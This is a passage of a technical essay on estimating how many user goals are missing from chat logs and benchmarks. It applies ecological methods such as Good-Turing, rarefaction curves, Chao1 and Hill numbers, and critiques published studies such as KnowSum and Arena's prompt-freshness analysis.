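An error of two percentage points matters little when the unseen share is 25%, but a much smaller error can matter when the share is close to zero. Suppose a log of 10,000 requests has four singletons and three doubletons. The estimated unseen share is 0.04%, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. For a service that receives ten million requests a day, that is an estimate of 4,000 daily requests with unseen goals, and one standard error either way gives a range from under 1,000 to over 7,000.

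A guarantee of small absolute error can say little about how good an estimate is. If the mix of goals stays fixed, the unseen share shrinks towards zero as the log grows, so always guessing zero would eventually give a tiny absolute error too. A better test is whether the error is small relative to the unseen share. On the 1,000-request log, this relative error is about 7%, which is good. It would be much higher if the log had only a handful of singletons instead of hundreds.

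No method can guarantee a small relative error for every possible mix of goals. However, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that f1/n does about as well as any method can when rare goals follow a power law.

### Whether a better formula helps

Lee and Böhme tried to improve on f1/n, which uses only the singletons, by including the other counts. One of their estimators removes nearly all of the bias by starting with f1/n, subtracting f2 divided by the number of possible pairs of requests, adding f3 divided by the number of possible triples, and so on. For the log, the first correction is 60/499,500, which changes 25% to 24.99%. The bias of f1/n was already tiny, and in their experiments the new estimator's overall error was about the same.

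They then went after the overall error. Many different formulas have almost the same expected value but vary by different amounts from sample to sample. Lee and Böhme wrote a program that starts with one formula, makes random changes to it, and keeps the versions with the lowest estimated error for the sample at hand. They tested it on six kinds of artificial population with 200 classes each:

| Sample size | Average squared error compared with f1/n |
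|---|---|
| 100 | 74% |
| 200 | 77% |
| 400 | 84% |

A search took about seven minutes on average. The new formulas did worse in only one case, at 103%, with a sample of 100 from the most uneven population, in which a few classes were very common and many were rare. Of the six populations, this one is probably the most similar to chat requests, but the new formulas did better on it too when samples were larger.

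Cutting the squared error by a fifth cuts the error itself by only about a tenth. Lee and Böhme also measured error against the average unseen share for samples of that size, rather than the share for the particular sample. Even if the whole gain applied to the log, the standard error would fall by less than 0.2 points.

Better formulas might matter more for small samples, where one singleton can change the estimate a lot. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of asking a language model the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which came up only once, so f1/n was 3/15, or 20%. One more singleton would have made it 27%.

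To fix this, they move the estimate towards 50%, and move it further when singletons make up more of what has been seen. They compared this method with older ones in 360 experiments, with samples of 25 to 1,000 drawn from artificial populations, words from Shakespeare and Google's counts of words in books.

The new method and f1/n estimated the unseen share about equally well. In one uneven population, increasing the draws from 25 to 1,000 mattered far more than the choice of formula. A pessimistic measure of error (the average plus about two standard deviations) fell from 27.2 to 3.1 points for f1/n and from 27.1 to 3.2 for the new method. With the settings that Vipulanandan and colleagues used throughout, the correction would change the log's estimate from 25% to between 25.2% and 25.5%.

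With about ten draws, f1/n can be plainly wrong. Under the strictest sorting rule, all ten sample requests were singletons, so the estimated unseen share is 100%. The true share must be lower, because people will sometimes repeat one of those ten requests.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) avoids this by finding a self-consistent estimate. The method starts with a guess at the unseen share, scales down the shares of the seen classes to make room for it, and divides the guess equally among an estimated number of unseen classes. It then calculates the expected unseen share from these shares and repeats the process until the answer stops changing. In simulations with ten draws from each of 72 artificial populations, this was more accurate than several alternatives. It's a reasonable choice for a pilot study, but anyone with a chat log can usually sort more requests instead.

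### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error accounts only for random variation in which requests were sampled. The estimate f1/n is justified only if each held-out request can stand in for the next one, which requires three conditions.

- **The requests are independent.** If every user sent each request twice, there would be no singletons and the estimate would be zero, no matter how many goals were missing. Real logs do contain repeats and follow-ups from the same person.
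- **The mix of goals stays the same.** If people start using the model for something new next month, the estimate won't include it.
- **The labels are correct.** Every request that someone wrongly gives a goal of its own becomes a false singleton.

Suppose the clustering software missed some paraphrases, so 50 of the log's 250 singletons belong to common goals. Moving those 50 requests to those goals leaves 200 singletons among the same 1,000 requests, so the estimated unseen share falls from 25% to 20%.

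Only one request in twenty had the wrong label, but this shifted the estimate by five percentage points, nearly three times the standard error. The corrected figure of 20% is outside both 95% intervals around 25%. None of the improved formulas would have helped, because they all start from the same wrong counts.

A bigger log doesn't fix this either. If 5% of requests get a false goal of their own, f1/n can't fall much below 5%, even when the log contains every goal people have. Chiu and Chao simulated the problem for DNA sequencing, where a misread sequence can look like a new species. They took samples of 2,000 to 10,000 individuals from populations of 2,000 species and gave each individual a 10% chance of being misread as something new. The number of singletons kept rising as the sample grew, whereas it eventually fell when there were no errors.

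Plotting f1 as the log grows is therefore a useful check for bad labels, though f1 could also rise because there are a great many rare goals.

Chiu and Chao also propose ignoring the observed singletons and predicting how many there should be from the goals that appeared two, three and four times. Their formula simplifies to

predicted f1 = 4f2²/(3f3) − f2f3/(2f4)

which for the log is 160 − 50 = 110, far below the 250 observed. Following their method, we would discard the other 140 singletons, leaving 860 requests and an unseen share of 110/860, or 12.8%. On a sample of viruses from pig faeces, the same correction reduced 8,025 singletons to 2,831 and the unseen share from 80% to 59%.

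The 140 singletons in the log beyond the predicted number may not all be false, because the formula can predict too few. It starts from a lower bound on the number of singletons. In the simulations, its predictions were also too low for smaller samples from very uneven populations, and the log is both fairly small and very uneven. With sparse data, the prediction can even be negative. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect diversity, had to work around this problem. A large gap between the predicted and observed singletons is a good reason to check the labels, but not to discard requests.

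Checking the labels is practical for chat logs, because anyone can read 250 requests and compare them with the list of other goals, whereas a biologist can't easily tell whether a strange DNA sequence is real. Reading a random 50 would give a rough answer. If ten of those matched goals already on the list, the log would have about 200 genuine singletons. The reviewer should also read some requests from the large groups, because correcting only the false singletons would push the estimate too low.

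False singletons distort estimates of the number of goals even more. Willis (2016), in *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons*, simulated populations of 5,000 species, with each species appearing about five times on average. With the correct singleton count, a standard estimator called Chao1 was typically off by about 6 species. Doubling the singletons raised the error to 264, and removing 80% of them raised it to 163. A method that ignored singletons was off by about 83 in every case. These populations were easy to estimate because nearly every species had already appeared. For real microbial data, Willis concludes that estimating the number of species without a reliable singleton count is "essentially impossible".

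## Rarefaction curves and the number of unseen goals

A rarefaction curve plots the expected number of distinct goals in a random subsample of a log against the subsample's size. For the made-up log of 1,000 requests, it starts at one goal for one request and ends at 400 goals for all 1,000. Extending the curve past the end of the log forecasts how many new goals further requests would bring. The curve would eventually level off at the richness, the total number of goals people have. The log contains good evidence about the curve up to 1,000 requests, fair evidence about the next thousand or two, and hardly any about where the curve levels off.

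### Inside the log

We could estimate the number of goals in 250 requests by drawing many random sets of 250 from the log and averaging, but an exact formula saves the trouble. Suppose a goal appears k times among n requests. A random subsample of m requests misses that goal only if all m come from the other n − k requests. If C(n, m) stands for the number of ways to choose m requests from n, the chance of this is C(n − k, m)/C(n, m). Adding up the chances of including each goal gives

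S(m) = Σ fk [1 − C(n − k, m)/C(n, m)]

where the sum is over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. As Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, point out, this estimate is right on average, and no other unbiased estimate varies less from sample to sample. For the log, it gives:

| Requests | Expected distinct goals | New goals per 100 requests since the row above |
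|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 76 |
| 250 | 155 | 53 |
| 500 | 255 | 40 |
| 750 | 333 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 27 |

The curve gets flatter because more and more requests repeat a goal already on the list. Removing one of the 1,000 requests at random loses a goal only if no other request has that goal, so the slope at the end of the curve equals the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share, which is 25%.

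### Comparing two benchmarks

A bigger benchmark usually contains more goals simply because it has more tasks. WildBench has 1,024 tasks and Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts, so comparing their variety requires first rarefying WildBench to 500 tasks. The comparison then shows which benchmark has more goals for the same amount of grading.

Comparing at equal sizes can hide most of the difference, though. Suppose the users of one service have 100 equally common goals, and the users of another have 1,000. A sample of 200 requests would contain about 87 goals from the smaller service and 181 from the larger one, so a tenfold difference would look like a twofold one. This happens because the sampled goals account for about 87% of the smaller service's traffic but only 18% of the larger one's. Raising the larger service's coverage to 87% takes about 2,000 requests, which would contain about 870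 goals and recover the true ratio.

Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, proposed this kind of comparison for ecologists. One of their examples uses beetles from an old-growth site and a second-growth site. The formulas give the following numbers of species for their data:

| Basis of comparison | Second-growth site | Old-growth site |
|---|---|---|
| Every beetle caught (976 and 237) | 140 | 112 |
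| Equal size (237 beetles) | 70 | 112 |
| Equal coverage (65%) | 31 | 112 |

The raw totals rank the sites in the wrong order because collectors caught four times as many beetles at the second-growth site. Comparing samples of equal size corrects the order, and comparing them at equal coverage shows a much larger gap between the sites.

*Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) combines the two approaches by letting researchers plot the same curve against either sample size or coverage. I'd report both for benchmarks, since size determines the cost of grading and coverage determines how complete the comparison is. The benchmarks being compared need the same rule for sorting prompts into goals. If a builder has filtered the prompts, the coverage figure applies only to requests that would pass that filter.

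### Why a flat curve doesn't mean a complete list

A rarefaction curve can nearly level off while many goals remain unseen, because its slope depends on how often new goals turn up, not on how many are left.

Suppose 1,000 rare goals each account for one request in 100,000, so together they make up 1% of requests. A log of 1,000 requests will contain about ten of these goals and miss about 990. If the log has captured every more common goal, the rarefaction curve will still look almost flat, because new goals appear only about once per hundred requests.

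Data cleaning can also flatten a curve. In *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*, Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary of about 5,000 AI terms from 879 award-winning papers and some existing glossaries. Their evidence for its coverage is a rarefaction curve and a statistical test showing that random 60% subsets covered, on average, significantly more than 80% of the dictionary.

However, the team had already removed every term that appeared in only one paper. This leaves no singletons among the extracted terms when counting by paper, so a curve drawn from the remaining terms must be flat at the end. The test has a similar problem. A term that appears in two papers has an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of appearing in a random 60% of them, and more widely used terms have a higher chance. If the subsets were made up of papers, the extracted terms would pass an 80% test no matter how many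 terms the dictionary lacked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage isn't exhaustive.

### The next thousand requests

The forecast that Corbet would find 75 new butterfly species in another two years came from a series that Good and Toulmin published in 1956. For t times as many further requests as the log already has, it predicts

new goals = f1t − f2t² + f3t³ − f4t⁴ + …

The alternating signs look odd, but they follow from a short calculation. Suppose a goal turns up λ times on average in a log of this size. If requests are independent and the goal is fairly rare, the chance that it turns up exactly k times is close to e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!, which is the Poisson distribution. The goal is absent from the log with probability e^(−λ), and it appears in the further requests with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The chance of both is

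e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ)(tλ − t²λ²/2! + t³λ³/3! − …)

The terms on the right are powers of t multiplied by the chances that the goal appears exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the log. Summing each of these chances over all goals gives the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and the rest.

For another 1,000 requests, t = 1 and the forecast for the log is

250 − 60 + 30 − 18 + 12 − 10 − 12 − 4 + 4 = 192 new goals.

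As expected, this is below 250, the estimated number of those requests with unseen goals. Under the Poisson assumptions, the expected squared error is about f1t² + f2t⁴ + f3t⁶ and so on, plus the number of new goals. For t = 1 that is 400 + 192 = 592, so the forecast of 192 has a typical error of about √592, or 24.

For another 2,000 requests, t = 2 and the forecast is about 1.07 billion new goals, far more than 2,000 requests could contain. The formula still gives the right answer on average over many logs, but its typical error at t = 2 is about 1.2 billion goals.

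Nearly all of the 1.07 billion comes from the eight most common goals, which provide the least information about what is missing. Four of them appeared 28 times each and contribute −4 × 2²⁸. The other four appeared 29 times each and contribute +4 × 2²⁹. If two of the goals that appeared 29 times had appeared 28 times instead, the forecast would be about minus 537 million.

*Species Abundance Distribution and Species Accumulation Curve* (Li and Li, 2020) shows that the Good-Toulmin series is the rarefaction formula continued past the end of the sample, and uses this to explain why the estimate becomes unstable once the log has doubled. In the paper's version of the formula, a goal that appeared k times adds 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ to the curve at x times the log's size. For x between 0 and 2, 1 − x lies between 1 and −1, so its powers stay small. At x = 3, which is the original log plus 2,000 more requests,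 1 − x is −2, and its powers grow rapidly in magnitude as k increases.

### Smoothing the forecast

An obvious fix is to use only the first few terms, but the answer then depends heavily on where we stop. Orlitsky and colleagues analyse a better method, which averages over many stopping points. For t = 2, the log gives:

| Last term included | Forecast for 2,000 more requests | Weight in the average |
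|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.8% |
| f1 | 500 | 26.3% |
| f2 | 260 | 32.9% |
| f3 | 500 | 21.9% |
| f4 | 212 | 8.2% |
| f5 | 596 | 1.6% |
| f6 | −44 | 0.1% |

The weighted average is about 354 new goals. Different stopping points tend to produce errors in opposite directions, so averaging partly cancels them. The common goals no longer affect the estimate, because every stopping point comes before f10.

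The weights are the binomial probabilities of getting zero to six successes in six trials, when each trial succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), or one third. Orlitsky and colleagues set the number of trials, called the truncation level, to half of log₂(nt²/(t − 1)), rounded up, which is 6 for this log.

Efron and Thisted introduced this estimator in 1976 without a guarantee of how well it would work for t above 1. Orlitsky and colleagues supplied one, and also a variant with a better guarantee. For this log, the variant uses four trials with a success probability of one half and gives 361 new goals. The two forecasts are close, and both are below 500, the number of further requests that are expected to have goals absent from the log.

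Orlitsky and colleagues also found that, for a fixed level of accuracy, the largest t at which any such method is reliable grows only in proportion to log n. This result measures error as a fraction of the number of further requests and assumes the worst possible mix of goals. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and that of a million is 13.8, so growing the request log from 1,000 to a million requests only doubles the multiple of its own size by which we can reliably extend it.

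The figure of 6,900 more requests for a log of 1,000 is not exact, because the multiplier depends on how much error we accept. Some mixes of goals are also much easier to extrapolate than the worst case. But unless we know more about the mix, we can't rely on any method to forecast for a hundred times the sample.

### A lower bound on the total

To estimate the total number of goals, we need to know how the unseen share divides among the unseen goals. We can't read this directly from the log, but we can use the log to infer a limit on how common those goals are likely to be.

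The calculation uses two results from the Good-Turing method. Unseen goals account for about f1/n of future requests, and goals that appeared once account for about 2f2/n. There are f1 of the latter, so each has an average share of 2f2/(nf1). A goal that never appeared should typically be no more common than one that appeared once. If every unseen goal had the same share as an average singleton, the number of unseen goals would be

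(f1/n) ÷ (2f2/(nf1)) = f1²/(2f2)

If the unseen goals are rarer than assumed, more of them are needed to make up the same unseen share. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on their number. Ecologists add this bound to the number of species already seen to get the Chao1 estimate of the total number of species.

For the log, the unseen share is 25%. The 250 singletons together account for an estimated 12% of future requests, or 0.048% each. Dividing 25% by 0.048% gives 521 unseen goals, and adding the 400 seen goals gives a total of 921. The goals in the log cover about 75% of requests but make up at most about 43% of all goals.

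The bound also follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality under the Poisson assumptions. The expected number of unseen goals is Σe^(−λ), the expected number of singletons is Σλe^(−λ), and twice the expected number of doubletons is Σλ²e^(−λ). By the inequality, the square of the second sum is at most the product of the other two. Rearranging gives the Chao1 formula, and the two sides are equal only if all goals are equally common. The more the goals vary in how common they are, the further the estimate can fall below the true number.

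The proof concerns expected values, so the estimate from a particular log can still exceed the true total by chance. False singletons can also push it above the true total. Removing the 50 false singletons considered earlier would reduce the unseen share by a fifth, but the estimated number of unseen goals by more than a third, from 521 to 333.

Chao and colleagues use this estimate to extend the rarefaction curve. They assume that the unseen goals are equally common and that their number equals the lower bound. The extended curve predicts 199 new goals in the next 1,000 requests, close to the 192 from the Good-Toulmin series, and 321 in the next 2,000, somewhat below the smoothed forecast of 354. They consider such extensions reliable only up to about two or three times the original sample size.

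In *The Rest is Silence*, Moss, Hajič and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to composers, treating each one as a species in RISM, a catalogue of musical sources from nearly 3,000 libraries and other institutions. The catalogue has 48,524 composers, and Chao1 gives a total of at least 78,432. Moss and colleagues correctly describe the resulting 62% completeness as an upper bound.

They also ran the estimate on the ten largest institutions alone and got 32,989 composers, far fewer than the full catalogue already contains. The small libraries hold works by composers who are missing from the large ones, so the ten largest are not a random sample. Someone who builds an evaluation set from the logs of a few big services could underestimate the number of user goals for the same reason.

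### Why the total stays unknown

The lower bound is of limited use because the upper bound is far above it. Haegeman and colleagues calculate an upper bound by assuming that every unseen species is as rare as possible, with a single individual in the whole community. To apply this to the log, suppose the service receives a billion requests a year and each unseen goal appears in only one of them. The estimated 25% of requests with unseen goals would then contain 250 million goals, so the log is consistent with anything from about 521 unseen goals to 250 million.

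Haegeman and colleagues show that large samples have this problem too. They took a sample of soil bacteria from Brazil, with 26,079 individuals and 2,880 species, and constructed three communities it could have come from, with 10,000, 100,000 and one million species. The common species are the same in all three, and the rarest species together make up 0.5% of individuals in each. The three rarefaction curves are practically identical up to the size of the sample. Chao1 gives 4,604 species, which is a valid lower bound for all three communities but doesn't help distinguish them.

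This is because very rare species hardly ever appear twice. A species with a share p far below 1/n adds about mp to the expected number of species in a subsample of m individuals. Summed over all the rare species, this gives about m times their total share, regardless of how many species make up that share.

The same thing happens with requests. Suppose 0.5% of requests have very rare goals. There could be 250 such goals, each with a share of one in 50,000, or five million, each with a share of one in a billion. Either way, about five of the log's 1,000 requests will have one of these goals, and those goals will usually all be singletons. Because the counts are almost always the same, no formula based on them can distinguish the two cases.

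The total number of goals may not be finite. Li and Li note that many real curves never level off. They give the example of estimating a town's population by recording everyone you meet in the street, where you keep meeting new tourists from distant countries and never see the same one twice. Some requests to a chatbot may also never recur, especially under a strict sorting rule.

A researcher can get a single estimate by assuming that goal frequencies follow a particular curve, as Fisher did for butterflies. But the assumed curve determines the estimated number of very rare goals, and the researcher can't tell from the log whether the curve is right. Haegeman and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of such methods, even when the methods produce narrow confidence intervals.

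Orlitsky and colleagues mention another way to make the problem solvable: assume that no species is rarer than some known share. This would be hard to defend for chat requests, but a builder could instead ask how many goals each account for at least, say, one request in 10,000. There can be no more than 10,000 such goals, and a log of a million requests would be practically certain to contain all of them.

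### When the estimate ranks communities backwards

Even if the totals are wrong, we might hope that the log with the higher Chao1 estimate really does have more goals behind it. Haegeman and colleagues constructed three communities where the opposite is true. They drew samples of 20,000 individuals from each and averaged the results:

| Community | True number of species | Species seen | Chao1 estimate |
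|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 50,000 | 4,800 | 15,000 |
| C2 | 200,000 | 2,400 | 8,300 |
| C3 | 1,000,000 | 690 | 1,800 |

C3 has twenty times as many species as C1, but its Chao1 estimate is about an eighth as large. A few extremely common species take up most of the sample from C3, and nearly all the others are too rare to appear in it. C1 is more even, so many more of its species appear.

These communities are artificial, so they don't show how often real logs would be ranked in the wrong order. But a chat service with a few very popular uses and an enormous number of obscure ones would resemble C3. Its log could look much less varied than that of a specialised service with fewer goals in total.

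### Measures that depend less on rare goals

Haegeman and colleagues recommend measuring diversity in ways that give rare species less weight. They use a family of measures called Hill numbers, which are defined by

D = (Σ pᵠ)^(1/(1 − q))

where p is the share of each goal and q controls how much the common goals count. With q = 0, every goal counts equally and D is the richness. As q approaches 1, D approaches e raised to the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, and ecologists call this value the Shannon diversity. With q = 2, D is 1/Σp², the Simpson diversity. If all goals are equally common, every one of these measures equals the number of goals, so we can read a Hill number as an "effective number" of goals.

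Simpson diversity is the easiest to estimate, because Σp² is the chance that two random requests share a goal. We can estimate this chance by checking every pair of requests in the log. About 0.84% of pairs match, which gives a Simpson diversity of 119. This means the traffic is as concentrated as it would be with 119 equally common goals.

Rare goals hardly affect this figure. Three quarters of the matching pairs come from the eight most common goals, and singletons contribute none. Haegeman and colleagues also show that Simpson diversity depends only on the rarefaction curve's height at a sample size of two, which is the expected number of species in such a sample. Richness depends on the curve's height at an infinite sample size, so estimating it requires the most extrapolation from the data.

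Shannon diversity lies between these extremes. Haegeman and colleagues found that they could reliably estimate both Shannon and Simpson diversity in nine soil and seawater samples, but their richness estimates ranged very widely. However, the estimated unseen share was at most 5.5% in those samples, compared with 25% in the log.

This difference matters a good deal for Shannon diversity. Suppose the unseen goals are equally common and together account for a share u of requests. If there are 1,000 times as many of them as we thought, but their combined share is the same, the Shannon diversity is 1000ᵘ times as large. That is 1.4 times as large for an unseen share of 5%, and 5.6 times for a share of 25%. The Simpson diversity of the log would change by less than 2%. I'd therefore trust Simpson diversity for a log like this one, and Shannon diversity only once the unseen share is a few percent.

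Neither Shannon nor Simpson diversity is a substitute for the number of unseen goals. In the three artificial communities, Shannon diversity is 640 for C1, 100 for C2 and 15 for C3, the same backward order that Chao1 produced. That order is correct for Shannon diversity because C1 is the most even, but it doesn't mean that C1 has the most species. Similarly, a Simpson diversity of 119 describes how concentrated the traffic is, and doesn't mean that 119 prompts would cover every goal.

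### Estimating how many theorems a model knows

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies the smoothed forecast to language models. Its method, KnowSum, estimates how many facts of a certain kind, such as theorems or diseases, a model could name if someone kept asking. The statistics are the same, with these facts as the "species" instead of user goals.

For theorems, the team asked each of nine models for 20 theorem names, and repeated the request 30,000 times. They kept names that they could find on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and merged names that led to the same page. They then counted how many theorems each model had named once, twice and so on, and forecast how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. Here are four of the models:

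| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but the estimates rank GPT-4o higher. They also rank Qwen2.5-7B above GPT-3.5, although Qwen2.5-7B named only about half as many theorems. The team argues that the change in ranking makes sense for the two OpenAI models, since GPT-4o had more training data.

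To check the method, they used a half, a third or a quarter of the answers (t = 1, 2 and 3, respectively) to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions closely matched the true numbers, which is good evidence that smoothing works over that range.

The published totals, however, use t = 100. Each model gave up to 600,000 answers, and the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. Orlitsky and colleagues express their guarantee as a mean squared error on a scale where always guessing the midpoint scores 0.25. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for this type of smoothing at t = 100 is 0.83, which is too weak to rule out forecasts worse than that guess. The forecasts could still be accurate if the models' answers are easy to extrapolate, but a test at t = 3 can't show that they are accurate at t = 100.

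Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates stopped rising much after about t = 80. This sounds like evidence that the models had run out of theorems, but the formula levels off whatever the model knows. They kept the truncation level fixed at 6, 8 or 10 for each model and task. As t grows with a truncation level of 6, the forecast approaches

6f1 − 15f2 + 20f3 − 15f4 + 6f5 − f6

which no longer contains t. On the made-up log of 1,000 requests, this limit is 992 new goals. With a truncation level of 8 it is 1,132, and with 10 it is 532. The forecast flattens in all three cases, at levels that differ by a factor of two, even though the data are identical.

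One of KnowSum's other tests shows how strongly this setting can affect the results. The models answered 340 biomedical questions, and the team credited them with the medical keywords attached to each question they got right. They then estimated what fraction of each model's total they had already seen. The formula gives the following fractions if every keyword appeared exactly once:

| Truncation level | Fraction seen if every keyword is a singleton | Fraction reported |
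|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.7% | 15% for both models |
| 8 | 11.6% | 12% for five models, 14% for one |
| 10 | 9.5% | 10% for the only model |

Eight of the nine reported fractions are what anyone would get from the truncation level alone, without looking at the models' answers.

Some of the theorem and disease estimates are also inconsistent with each other. The team counted theorems both alone and as part of a broader set that included lemmas, laws and other mathematical results. For DeepSeek-V3, they estimate a total of 241 theorems but only 203 results of all kinds. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures are 515 and 478. For Mistral-7B, they estimate 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 diseases altogether. A part can't be larger than the whole, so at least one estimate in each pair must be wrong. Mistral-7B's gap of 447 diseases is larger than the 125-theorem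 difference that puts GPT-4o ahead of GPT-3.5.

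## Heavy-tailed requests and what they do to the estimates

We can't tell from a log how many very rare goals lie behind it, but we may find a pattern in the log that we can extend. The usual candidate is a power law, in which the j-th most common goal has a share of requests proportional to 1/jˢ, for some exponent s above 1. If s is 1.6, the share falls to about a third each time the rank doubles, so the 2,000th goal is about a third as common as the 1,000th. This distribution is called heavy-tailed because the many rare goals together still account for a substantial share of requests.

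The opposite case is a geometric distribution, in which each goal's share of requests is a fixed fraction of the previous goal's share. If that fraction is a half, the 20th goal accounts for only one request in a million, and a log of a few thousand requests will contain nearly everything people ask for.

### How often people ask something new

Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, has measured the novelty of prompts directly. Its *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles (two-model comparisons) between May and December 2024. The team counted two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a cut-off they chose by reading pairs of prompts. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day.

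This comes close to measuring the unseen share directly, with the earlier days as the log and today's prompts as the next requests. Novelty fell at first as the log grew, then settled at 70% to 80%, where Arena expects it to stay in the long run.

It can't stay there if visitors keep drawing from the same mix of goals, because the unseen share would fall towards zero. Perhaps it was falling too slowly to notice in eight months. The mix may also have been changing. In the week of August 8, for example, an update to GPT-4o led many visitors to ask how many r's are in "strawberry". Or the matching rule may be so fine that some prompts will never have a duplicate. Requests for a birthday poem for an aunt and a verse about a colleague's retirement could easily fall below the cut-off, although both ask for a poem.

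*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high duplication among Arena's prompts within each month and substantial duplication between months, and warns that developers could train their models to do well on the recurring prompts. This is compatible with Arena's figure of 75% novelty, which leaves a quarter of prompts that resemble something from an earlier day. A heavy-tailed distribution produces both repetition and novelty, because a few requests recur constantly and a great many hardly recur.

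Differences in wording probably don't explain all of the novelty. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users settled within a handful of sessions on a few ways of phrasing requests, and reused them for a much more varied set of tasks.

### How concentrated the common tasks are

Anthropic's figures give a different picture because they use the fixed O*NET list of work tasks. The January edition, by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found over 3,000 of these tasks on Claude.ai. In the following edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that usage there had become less concentrated, while usage through its API, which businesses and developers build into their own software, had not:

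| Share of the ten most common tasks | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| API | not reported | 28% | 32% | 33% |

The drop on Claude.ai happened partly because coding work moved to the API. People also used Claude less for coursework (12% of conversations, down from 19%) and more for personal matters (42%, up from 35%). Concentration on the API stayed about the same despite the added coding work, partly because the coding tool Claude Code divides a job into small calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks. The unit being counted is still changing. Anthropic reported in June that sessions increasingly consist of long agentic tasks.

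Almost all the tasks in the February sample of a million conversations had appeared in an earlier sample. Novelty is therefore close to zero if only tasks absent from the earlier sample count as new, but 75% under Arena's rule. Because the tasks come from a fixed list, near-complete coverage isn't evidence that people have few goals.

The top-ten share is also a poor measure of the tail, because the other 81% of conversations in February could be spread evenly over thousands of tasks or concentrated in a few dozen. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) examined the whole distribution in an earlier Anthropic dataset. Of 3,514 tasks, the top 5% (about 176) accounted for 59% of usage, and the other 3,300 or so accounted for 41%. The median task accounted for 0.006%, or one conversation in about 17,000. A random evaluation set of 1,024 prompts would miss a task that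 rare 94% of the time.

We can use their figures for a rough test of the power law. The most common task had a share of 4.794%, the task a quarter of the way down the ranking had 0.017%, and the task halfway down had 0.006%. From the top to the quarter mark, each doubling of the rank divided the share by about 1.8 on average. From the quarter mark to the halfway mark, one doubling divided it by 2.8. A power law would give the same factor throughout, so no single power law fits the whole list. The second factor corresponds to an exponent s of about 1.5, which is well within the heavy-tailed range, but this estimate is weak evidence because it uses only two points.

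The rarest tasks, which matter most for estimating what is unseen, are missing from the data. The smallest share Agarwal and colleagues list is 0.002%. If that is a share of all four million interactions in the dataset, it represents about 80, so the table contains no singletons. Google's data have a similar limitation. According to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, Google matched nearly 15 million interactions from April 2026 to more than 4,000 O*NET tasks, but counted a task as reached only if its usage crossed a threshold. In the median occupation with any recorded use, 21% of tasks crossed it.

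### Looking for the curve in a chat log

A plot of each goal's frequency against its rank, with a fitted exponent, would be better evidence than any of these summaries. Biton and Friedman (2026) came close to producing one for WildChat in *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, a study of semantic caches. They embedded the first 100,000 WildChat requests and report that frequency plotted against rank follows a power law (is Zipfian) at every similarity cut-off.

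However, they give no exponent, and they plotted the number of neighbours each request has rather than the number of requests for each goal. A goal with 100 similar requests therefore contributes 100 points to their plot instead of one. In their appendix, they also describe a distinct step in WildChat's curve that most of the other datasets' curves lack.

Their cluster sizes are more useful. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is a very loose cut-off, the average WildChat cluster had only 1.36 requests, which implies about 73,500 clusters among 100,000 requests. At least about 47,000 of those clusters must be singletons, since that is the number if every other cluster has exactly two requests, and larger clusters would mean more singletons. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share would therefore be at least 47%.

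That figure is probably too high for user goals. Biton and Friedman found that clusters overlap, so a request alone in its cluster may still be similar to a request in another. But cluster sizes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5, which they interpret as a few extremely popular topics and a long tail of unique requests.

*Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives an exponent of about 1.2 for queries about code and documentation, and reports that the top 10% of queries account for 45% of traffic. These figures are inconsistent, because with 10,000 distinct queries and an exponent of 1.2, the top 10% would account for about 90% of traffic. The paper also describes conversational queries as uniformly distributed with minimal repetition, so its exponent wouldn't apply to ordinary chat.

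This is good evidence that requests are heavy-tailed under any rule fine enough to separate the things people ask for, but weak evidence that they follow a power law. The power law is still useful to work through because it shows how a heavy tail affects each estimate.

### Why the list keeps growing

Statisticians usually describe a power law by its index α, which equals 1/s and lies between 0 and 1. Larger values mean heavier tails. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* defines α by counting the goals that each make up at least a share x of requests. This count grows like x^(−α) as x gets smaller. With α = 0.625, for example, lowering x from one request in 1,000 to one in 10,000 makes the count 4.2 times as large.

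A log of n requests contains most of the goals with shares well above 1/n and few of those with shares well below it. The number of goals with a share of at least 1/n is proportional to n^α, so D, the number of distinct goals in the log, also grows as n^α.

We can find α from the slope of the rarefaction curve. If D is proportional to n^α, the slope at n requests is αD/n. The slope at the end of the curve is also f1/n, the Good-Turing estimate. Setting the two equal gives

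α = f1/D

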